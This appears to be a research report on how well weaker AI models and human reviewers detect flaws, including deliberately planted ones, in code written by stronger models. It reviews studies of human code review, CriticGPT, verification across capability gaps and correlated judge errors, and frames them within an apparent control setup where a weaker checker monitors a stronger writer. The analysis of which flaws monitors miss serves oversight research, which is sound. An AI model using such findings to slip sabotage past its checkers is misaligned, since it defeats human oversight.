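Logistic regression is a simple statistical formula, here based on factors such as the size of the change, the author's experience and earlier faults in the same file. The other two are language models that Meta adapted to its own code. iCodeLlama does better than the regression at 5 per cent but slightly worse at 50, which is why the top of the ranking needs its own measure. Even with the best model, the top 5 per cent would be about 9,050 changes containing about 80 severe faults, or one for every 113 changes.

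These percentages are values of *q*. A fault counts as caught once the change is held back, which amounts to setting *h* at 1. At a budget of 5 per cent, the best model picked out about five times as many faults as random choice. The advantage grows as the budget shrinks, so it may be larger at 1 per cent, but the invented example's *q* of 0.3 requires a factor of 30 at that budget. With a factor of five, *q* would be 0.05 and the catch rate 4 per cent.

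Training on known faults more than doubled iDiffLlama's result at the smallest budget. A general model that has never seen examples of the flaws lacks this advantage. The regression also relied on the history of files and authors, which a new solution to an APPS exercise doesn't have.

Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, has reported better figures for a model that flags risky code changes, in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). On 2024 data held out for testing, 92.6 per cent of the changes the model flagged were risky, and it flagged 78.8 per cent of all the risky ones. According to the paper, about 5 per cent of Prime Video's code changes cause incidents. That is about 30 times the rate of severe faults in Meta's data, which makes it much easier to fill a short list with risky changes. The developers had not yet tried the model during live events.

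All such results depend on knowing which changes were faulty. Except at companies that investigate every incident, researchers usually have to infer this from later repairs. Tran and colleagues compared methods for finding repairs of security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two methods that used the same information had only 16 repairs in common, while one found 113 that no other method found and the other found 145. Planting a flaw avoids this problem because whoever planted it knows where it is.

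### Do people recognise a flaw when they read it?

Controlled experiments give some idea of *h*. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java. The researchers had inserted a security flaw but did not tell the participants. 80 participants reviewed code with an SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets text from a user become part of a database command. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which let users gain an unfair advantage.

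In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants found the injection, but only 14 of the 66 found the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the injection and another 7 found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 participants, 41 per cent of the total, never found the flaw.

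*Less is More* (2022) describes a similar experiment with 150 developers and 160 lines of code. One inserted flaw wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Some participants got no special instructions, while others were told to look for security problems, with or without a checklist. Adding a checklist to that instruction made little difference.

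The table combines the two experiments. The last column is based on an assumed 0.3 probability that the checker sends the flawed program to a reader.

| Inserted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt | Catch rate with a prompt, if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% | 24% |
| Unchecked negative number | 21% | 32% | 10% |
| Password in error log | 3% | 46% | 14% |
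| Outdated MD5 method | 21% | 62% | 19% |

A checker's flag already prompts people to look for a flaw, so the middle column of percentages is the better guide to *h*. Only the best-known flaw reaches the 0.8 used in the invented example. The researchers planted all four flaws, but they chose common types and did not try to make them hard to find.

The flaws in APPS solutions would usually be errors of logic. The nearest equivalent in the study by Braz and colleagues is an ordinary bug, added to test whether participants were paying attention. It affected only an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 participants (52 per cent) found it. In eight of the explanations for missing the unchecked number, the participant had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. So even when someone checks a program, an honest mistake can hide a planted flaw if the reader finds the mistake and stops looking.

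The results also depend on who reviews the code. Before the experiment in *Less is More*, two security engineers tried the task and found both flaws. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw in the first review. The participants were volunteers working online. A paid inspector who can run a short program on test inputs should do better than someone who only reads it.

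### The effect of rarity on inspectors

Every participant in these experiments was given a flawed program. But in the invented example, people read programs in batches of 10, and seven batches in ten contain no planted flaw. On average, 3 per cent of the programs they read are flawed, which is 30 times the rate under random inspection but still low enough to affect how people search.

Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target among other objects. They missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

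*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most comparisons, targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of the displays. The paper distinguishes between people missing targets because they become less able to tell them from other objects and because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Ability showed no reliable change. The demand for evidence rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and professionals were no less prone to it than novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to find the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

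Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the displays whether their minds had been on the task. One group saw a target in 10 per cent of the displays and the other in 50 per cent. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10 per cent group.

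None of these experiments used code. Checking a search display takes seconds, while checking a program takes minutes and requires reasoning. If boredom causes most of the misses, a reader with 10 programs should be less affected than someone with 1,420 displays. If people instead demand more evidence before reporting a problem, a short list helps less. A reader who has just found nine programs sound may be too ready to explain away an odd line in the tenth.

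Remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several changes, including pairing searchers and slowing them down. People found more of the rare targets only when they were given short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms. Feedback has to be limited to the bursts, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every display makes the shift larger when targets are rare. For code, the equivalent would be to give inspectors occasional batches with many known flaws and tell them afterwards what they had missed. This would also measure *h* directly, but every practice program would use up inspection time, and there may be only enough for 10 programs.

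## Why does a weaker model miss subtle flaws in code?

A person who reads ten programs out of 1,000 depends on the checker to pick the right ten. A weak checker may pick badly because it can't solve the exercise, and so can't work out what a correct program would do. Or it may be able to work that out but be unable to tell, without running the program, what the program actually does. It may also have learned enough to find the flaw but not use that knowledge when asked whether the program is correct.

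Each cause has a different remedy. A checker that lacks ability has to be replaced with a stronger model, while one that can't follow the code may only need a way to run it. If the checker has the knowledge but doesn't use it, better training or instructions may be enough. Researchers have found evidence for all three causes, much of it in a study OpenAI published in June 2024.

### OpenAI's critic study

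OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on paid contractors' ratings of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes became more subtle as the model improved, which made them harder for the contractors to spot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out such mistakes. CriticGPT and the models behind ChatGPT all belonged to the GPT-4 family, so the checker was about as strong as the writer. The study's evidence on weaker checkers comes from smaller models the team also trained.

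Contractors planted the flaws in the main test by adding subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. They then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They also had access to a critic model, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to ensure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. These flaws are therefore more like those in the 2023 experiments than accidental mistakes are, although here people, rather than a model, planted them.

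After planting a bug, the contractor compared and rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, but CriticGPT's training included far more code with known bugs.

For comparison, other contractors from the same pool reviewed the programs themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, starting with the most important: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software library in question, and some bugs were hard to spot. They add that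 some people could surely beat the models. The result still suggests that the 0.8 probability of recognising a flaw, used in the example of 1,000 programs, is optimistic for an ordinary paid reviewer.

CriticGPT also helped with naturally occurring mistakes. When a contractor had already found a bug in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63 per cent of the time. In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when second contractors had no critique.

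### Flaws found and false claims

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include problems that don't exist. In one published example, ChatGPT had written a program that was supposed to open files only from a folder called `/safedir`. The program checked whether the file's location began with that name, so it would also have accepted a folder called `/safedir2`. CriticGPT caught this error, but it also complained that the program opened files only for reading, which was all the task required. At least one of CriticGPT's comments on an encryption program written by a human was false.

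McAleese and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the length of the critiques. For each program, they generated 28 possible critiques and kept the one with the highest value of *r* + *λn*, where *r* is the predicted human rating, *n* is the number of passages it comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each comment. Raising *λ* increased the average number of comments from two to five. The critiques then covered more of the serious problems but also contained more false or trivial complaints, so changing *λ* shifted the balance between the two without improving both.

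Because of its training, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT at every level of coverage. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts did better than CriticGPT did at any setting, mainly because they deleted wrong comments. Contractors working alone made the fewest false claims, so their low catch rate came partly from making fewer claims.

The trade-off matters when people can audit only a few programs. A critic that lists five problems in every program will name many real flaws. But people can't use its lists to choose which ten programs to read unless the problems it lists in flawed programs are more serious, or stated with more certainty, than those it lists in sound ones.

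### Lack of ability

McAleese and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training classifiers, which output only the probability that a program is good. The classifiers had to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, with equal numbers of each. Small models did poorly, and performance rose steadily with size, though the test doesn't show what the small models lacked. Since a low probability marks a program as suspicious, this is fairly direct evidence that a small checker would be bad at ranking programs with planted flaws as more suspicious than unaltered ones.

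The team's experiment with competition problems looks more like a case of people lacking the ability to spot flaws. The problems resembled those in CodeContests. ChatGPT wrote many programs for each problem, until one had passed the tests and one had failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which had passed, without running either. They did worse as the problems got harder, and giving them a critique of each program did not help significantly.

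The critic was an early model of GPT-4's size and wrote one critique per program, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a solution. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in computation explains the result. The critic probably couldn't have solved most of these problems in one attempt either. The same would be true of GPT-3.5 on the competition problems in APPS, so it would have had no correct method to compare with GPT-4's.

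However, a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge other programs for it. Gu and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a model solved a problem and how well it distinguished correct programs for that problem from counterfeits, their term for plausible wrong ones. Results from CodeJudge-Eval, the test with 1,860 APPS programs, suggested the same. Being able to solve the problem isn't always necessary, either. Anyone who knows that 1900 was not a leap year can reject the one-line leap-year program, even if they can't write a better one.

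A checker also needs to know what kinds of flaw exist. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 227 studies of models that look for security flaws. They found that models do much better on common types than on rare ones. In the training and testing collections taken from real software, the 25 most common types typically make up about 80 per cent of the labelled flaws. Another 555 types from the standard catalogue do not appear in any collection they analysed. Most of this work concerns accidental flaws in C and C++, and an APPS exercise has few places for a security flaw, but a model is likely to miss a kind of error it has rarely seen in any setting where that error occurs.

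A good explanation can also be useless to a model that lacks the knowledge to act on it. In *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), models had to repair statistical programs that ran normally but fitted their data badly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters repaired 33 per cent of the programs when given raw diagnostic figures, and 50 per cent when given a plain-language description instead. A 7-billion-parameter model repaired none in either case. On APPS, however, GPT-3.5 repaired more programs once GPT-4 had explained what was wrong with them.

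A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 500 C programs, each with a property to check, such as whether the program always finishes. Half of the programs violated the property. Mistral's models, which ranged from 8 billion to 675 billion parameters, caught between 41 and 51 per cent of the violations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, caught 84 per cent. All 14 models were better at confirming that a property held than at catching violations, so a high overall score could hide a poor catch rate.

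### Losing track of what the code does

To find a flaw by reading, a checker has to work out what the program does, which may differ from its apparent purpose. Gu and colleagues tested this by showing models a program and an input, without the exercise description, and asking for the output. The models did well on correct programs but much worse on counterfeits with inputs that the counterfeits handled wrongly. In those cases, GPT-3.5 and the open models often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, in some tests more often than they gave the actual output.

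GPT-4 still made this error, though less often. One function was supposed to check whether brackets match, but its first lines mistakenly returned "False" for any text containing a closing bracket, including `()`. GPT-4 reasoned that those lines did not apply to `()` because the closing bracket came after an opening one. That condition would make sense in a working bracket checker, but it was not in the code.

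A program with a subtle flaw is nearly the same as a correct one, so a reader who relies on its apparent purpose will get most of its behaviour right but miss the case where it fails. Bayer and colleagues had a language model sort 1,069 missed violations by cause. The most common cause, at 44 per cent, was that the checker overlooked the unusual case that triggers the fault. In 19 per cent, the checker's reasoning contained an error.

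One program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number that can't be negative, stopping when it reaches zero. If the number starts odd, it skips zero and wraps round from 1 to a very large odd number, so the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3 noticed the wrapping but concluded that the number would eventually reach zero.

Longer programs are also harder to follow. Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without reasoning first, caught 90 per cent of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32 per cent in programs of 101 to 200 lines, though it remained good at confirming sound programs. APPS solutions are mostly short, so length should have been less of a problem for GPT-3.5.

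Kaniewski and colleagues report a similar weakness in security work. Models often rely on superficial patterns in the text, and their accuracy falls when researchers rename variables or change the layout without changing what the code does. Models also do poorly on flaws that involve several files, even when given all the files.

Newer models still make errors of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examines mistakes that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, made when judging whether two programs in different languages do the same thing. In 21 cases, o4-mini got the general method right but a detail of the execution wrong, for instance by missing that one program never updated a variable. It misunderstood the property that decided the answer in only 6 cases.

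Training on records of running programs helps a model predict what code will do. CWM, which was trained this way, correctly predicted the output of 85 per cent of the short Python programs in one benchmark, according to *Debugging code world models* (2026). But a checker usually has to try more than one input. If its errors were independent, a checker with that accuracy would get at least one of five outputs wrong 56 per cent of the time, and each wrong output could lead it to miss a flaw or report one that isn't there.

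The obvious remedy is to let the checker run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI reviewer and say that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. When they gave GPT-5 access to a project's whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. They report the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much running the code contributed. An APPS solution stands alone, so of the two changes, only running the code would help.

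A checker that can run the code still needs judgement. In the critic study, the contractors could run the code but found fewer planted bugs than models that could only read it. Each run shows the output for one input, so the checker has to choose an input that exposes the flaw and know what the right output would be, which again depends on how well it understands the problem.

### Knowledge that the checker does not use

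CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it was compared with started from the same pre-trained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained on human ratings. Both therefore began with the same knowledge of programming, yet CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues measured how the share of missed bugs fell as ordinary ChatGPT models got larger, and extended the trend. They estimated that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much computing in pre-training to match CriticGPT. They call the extrapolation naive, but even a much smaller factor would mean that much of the knowledge needed to find the bugs was already in the pre-trained model. Contractors also preferred the trained critics among the smaller models, so the benefit was not confined to the largest.

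CriticGPT improved partly by learning which bugs contractors tend to plant. It learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and before the team added a search for longer critiques, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. But ChatGPT had also had more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount, CriticGPT caught more naturally occurring bugs and made fewer false claims, so it had also learned something more general. When the team left the programs with planted bugs out of its training, CriticGPT did much worse on both kinds of bug. Anyone who wanted to improve GPT-3.5 in the same way would therefore probably need planted bugs to train it on.

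McAleese and colleagues also looked at the 10 per cent of cases in which their largest classifier was most confidently wrong. People who read programs in the classifier's order, most suspect first, would have reached these flawed programs last. The critics still caught the planted bug in about 54 per cent of them. The team tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to draw out a model's knowledge.

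The 54 per cent has other possible explanations. The critics and the classifier were trained differently, so the critics' training may have covered things that the classifier's did not. A critique also has several chances to name the bug, while a classifier gives a single number. The figure doesn't show how often the critics would have reported equally serious problems in sound programs. It does show that a low suspicion score from one kind of checker is weak evidence that a program is safe, because another kind may find a flaw in it.

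Sometimes a model identifies a flaw and then dismisses it. Gu and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to count consonants but ignored capital letters. GPT-4 pointed this out but judged the program correct because it assumed capitals didn't matter, although an example in the exercise contained them. Bayer and colleagues found the same pattern in 27 per cent of the missed violations. A person who read the model's reasoning in those cases might have caught the flaw.

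Other researchers have looked for unused knowledge inside the models. As a model processes a program, it computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden states for correct and incorrect programs in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They looked for a consistent difference, which they then used to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, this method was right between 50 and 56 per cent of the time. Choosing by the models' stated confidence was right no more than 25 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

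The models' hidden states thus seem to contain information about correctness that is missing from their answers. But they may partly reflect who wrote the program, because the correct one was always the benchmark's reference solution and other models had written the three wrong ones. When Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues picked the program that a model was most likely to have written itself, they chose the correct one only 5 or 6 per cent of the time, far less often than by guessing, so the reference solutions evidently differed from the other programs in more than correctness.

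Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove such differences by making pairs of programs that were identical except for the fault. On BigCodeBench, the models' hidden states separated these pairs well, but the difference found this way did not help rank ordinary attempts at the tasks. The best way to read the hidden states also varied by benchmark. The hidden states do seem to contain some information about faults, but nobody has yet turned it into a dependable suspicion score.

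A model can also both lack a skill and fail to use knowledge it has. Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for about ten minutes on 3,208 records from a tool that works through a program's possible paths and shows where the program fails. They tested the model with and without this training, and with and without time to reason before answering.

| Qwen3-8B | Violations caught | Sound programs confirmed |
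|---|---|---|
| No extra training, immediate answer | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| No extra training, with reasoning | 48.0% | 85.4% |
| Extra training, immediate answer | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Extra training, with reasoning | 67.3% | 78.0% |

Reasoning alone did not help the model catch violations, and training alone helped a little. Together they raised the catch rate by 18 percentage points, above that of the untrained Qwen3-32B when it answered immediately. The model apparently had to learn what to look for before extra time helped. The fall in the last column is mostly due to unfinished answers rather than more false alarms. When the trained model reasoned, it often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and Bayer and colleagues counted those cases as wrong. When it did reach a verdict, it confirmed 90.8 per cent of the sound programs and caught 77.1 per cent of the violations.

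GPT-3.5 judged APPS programs better when Tong and Zhang had it analyse them first, so it had some knowledge that a direct question did not bring out. But it still often judged them wrongly, and GPT-4 did much better on the counterfeits even though both models reasoned before answering. Better instructions alone would probably not have made GPT-3.5 a good checker of GPT-4's programs.

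## What happens to detection as the writer becomes stronger than the checker?

The number of flaws a checker catches depends on both the writer and the checker. A stronger writer makes fewer mistakes, but the same checker usually misses a larger share of them.

Most of the evidence for this comes from mathematics, general knowledge and logic rather than code, and none of the main studies involves deliberate deception. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) did include a task involving code, and found that skill at planting flaws rose faster with general ability than skill at finding them did.

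### Fifteen models judging one another's answers

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered the same problems and then judged one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, from school exercises to olympiad questions; 1,196 college-level questions in 14 subjects; and 901 reasoning tests, such as logic puzzles.

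Each model attempted every problem 64 times. Its ability as a writer was the share of its attempts that reached the right final answer, and a problem's difficulty was the average share of correct attempts at it across all 15 models. The checkers saw a problem and one attempt at it, but not the correct answer. They reasoned in writing and then gave a verdict.

Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison of catch rates would mix the effect of the writer's strength with the effect of the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer from each model per problem.

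On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of the mistakes when the writer was stronger, on all three kinds of problem. They also wrongly rejected a slightly smaller share of the right answers.

Suppose the weaker writer gets 50 problems out of 100 wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong. At those two catch rates, the checker misses 16 of the weaker writer's mistakes and about 17 of the stronger writer's. The stronger writer makes fewer mistakes, which roughly offsets the checker's lower catch rate. This may not hold for planted flaws, because a more able writer doesn't necessarily plant fewer of them.

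The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 is one of the larger ones, which may be partly because both models are from the Qwen family and may make some of the same mistakes. Qwen3-32B is smaller than Qwen2.5-72B but newer and better at mathematics. The other checkers' results show that the shared family can't be the whole explanation.

A catch rate can therefore go out of date when the writer improves, even if the checker stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors by the automatic graders used to train language models. It found that almost all the published error rates came from fixed sets of answers, although a model's answers change as it learns.

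### Mistakes that hold together

Zhou and colleagues think stronger writers' mistakes are harder to catch because their wrong answers are more coherent. Weak writers often contradict themselves, get simple sums wrong or stop without giving an answer, and a checker can reject such answers without solving the problem. A strong writer is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it.

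For example, suppose the question is how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. One writer finds 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and adds them up to 80. Another adds them correctly and answers 70. Both are wrong, because they count the 10 multiples of 10 twice, and the correct answer is 60. Anyone who can add will reject the first answer, but to reject the second, a checker has to notice that the writer didn't subtract the numbers counted twice.

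To test their explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing conclusions. The share of answers with at least one of these flaws fell as the writers' ability rose. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since other features of the answers may also change with ability, and GPT-4.1-mini could have overlooked more errors in the better-written answers. A more direct test would compare how often checkers catch the same writer's wrong answers with and without these flaws.

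The nearest programming equivalent of a surface error is a program that crashes or won't start. Running the tests exposes most of these before a checker reads the code, so the wrong programs that remain are probably more like the strong writers' wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to apply wherever correctness is well defined, but their experiments did not include programs.

Planted flaws may differ from honest mistakes in how easy they are to detect. When a writer misunderstands a problem, the rest of its solution usually fits the misunderstanding. A planted flaw may be in a program that otherwise uses the right method, where it could look out of place unless the writer chose one that fits in.

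Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models as checkers in a mode that produces much longer reasoning. Both still caught fewer mistakes when the writer was stronger. Unlike the standard models, they caught more mistakes on easier problems.

### When a better checker helps

One response to a stronger writer is to use a stronger checker. On average across all problems, models that were better at solving them were also better at judging answers. Zhou and colleagues measured judging by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct answers accepted, so a checker that guesses scores 0.5. The benefit of greater ability depended on how hard the problems were.

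- On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10 to 30 per cent of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65. In one group of these, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 per cent, but they judged answers almost equally well.
- On problems of medium difficulty, solved 40 to 50 per cent of the time, accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability.
- On easy problems, solved 80 to 90 per cent of the time, it also rose steadily at first. Among checkers that could solve more than about 90 per cent of the problems, small differences in ability went with large differences in judgement.

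As with programs, a model that could solve a problem could still misjudge other models' answers to it. Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly as many of the easiest problems as Qwen3-32B, but their balanced accuracy in judging answers differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the weaker checkers missed subtle errors by strong writers even when the checkers could solve the problem themselves.

On hard problems, checkers often went wrong by working out their own answer and comparing it with the writer's. This happened in 39.1 per cent of GPT-4o's false alarms on the hard set. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same study, report false alarms on 49.0 per cent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest quarter.

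This habit can make a checker worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the checker always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer and catches a wrong answer only when the writer chose the other wrong option, which is half the time if the choices are random. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25. Programming problems don't have a short list of possible answers, so this result is unlikely to carry over to APPS.

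Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers, keeping only the answers each one accepted and measuring how much the share of right answers rose. The gains were similar on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and when the writer was strong, mostly because neither checker raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points in those cases. On the reasoning problems, both checkers missed more than half of the strongest writer's mistakes, and Qwen2.5-7B caught slightly more than GPT-4o.

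If programs follow the same pattern, a checker better than GPT-3.5 would have helped most on introductory APPS problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved about half of the easy LeetCode questions on average, so such problems would be moderately difficult for them. On competition problems, even a checker as capable as GPT-4 might have added little.

A team could also use a weaker writer, whose mistakes the checker can catch. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. The writers had 64 attempts at each problem, so GPT-4o could reject many wrong answers and usually still have a right one left.

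### Checking proofs by leading models

The same pattern appears with much stronger writers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. The study shares two authors with *Variation in Verification*, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

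Human experts spent over 500 hours grading 200 solutions, which had 1,860 steps in total. They marked 780 steps as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake. About four in five solutions had at least one wrong step.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers. In the table, a checker counts as catching a flawed solution if it marks any step as wrong, even if the error is in a different step. This criterion is the closest match to deciding whether a whole program is suspicious.

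| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57% | 77% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 16% | 2% |

The weakest checkers approved nearly every step, so they also rejected few sound solutions. The checkers' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve very hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need a minimum of that ability to catch mistakes at all. Size was again a poor predictor of how well a model checks, as GPT-OSS-20B did far better than two models more than three times as large.

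In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result but proved it for only one input. A human grader noticed, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. A program that works for only some inputs can mislead a checker similarly.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three writers, with only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, and its mistakes were the easiest to catch. GPT-5 wrote more entirely correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch. A writer's ability is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its mistakes are to catch, and three writers are too few to measure how closely the two are related.

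Weak checkers did better with more time to reason. GPT-OSS-20B's score for judging steps, which combines the catch rate with the share of correct steps accepted, rose from 59.69 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.93 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts barely changed the score.

### Shared mistakes and the choice of checker

Repeated checks add little when the checker keeps missing the same flaws. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this mathematically. Let *α* be the probability that a checker accepts a particular wrong answer. If the checker reads the answer *k* times independently, it accepts the answer every time with probability *α*ᵏ.

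The outcome of repeated readings depends on how *α*, the chance that one reading misses a wrong answer, varies between answers. If *α* is 0.3 for every wrong answer, three readings let through 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If the checker always catches 70 per cent of wrong answers and never catches the other 30 per cent, any number of readings lets through 30 per cent. A single reading catches 70 per cent in both cases. The paper therefore recommends testing a checker on the actual writer's mistakes, because other models' mistakes may not reveal the ones it never catches.

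Using a different model as the checker should help if it makes different mistakes from the writer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap, adjusting for the fact that two accurate models often agree because both are usually right.

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so their results match on 82 per cent. An established measure of similarity is (*observed* − *expected*) ÷ (1 − *expected*), where both terms are shares of matching results. If the models match on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 55 questions instead of 10. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two wrong answers as a match only if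 they are the same, and to account for the probability each model gave to each option.

One study compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using two large sets of multiple-choice questions. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or basic design. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a developer, so their mistakes probably overlap more than those of two unrelated models with the same abilities.

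Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models also affects judgement. The nine models they tested as judges, on answers to 8,707 questions, gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent correct compared with 41.

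Models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. They accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models', after adjustments for each judge's general leniency and how convincing each writer's mistakes were. This is a reason not to use a second copy of the writer as the checker, even when nobody suspects the writer of deception.

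A checker from another developer is therefore a sensible choice, and Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found checking across model families particularly effective. A more capable checker understands more of the writer's work, but if the trend Goel and colleagues reported continues, it is also more likely to share the writer's mistakes.

A panel of checkers only partly avoids this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate their shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding judges helps so little because their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, then by a standard formula *n* judges are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* −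 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a *ρ* of 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6, and a panel of any size is worth at most 5.

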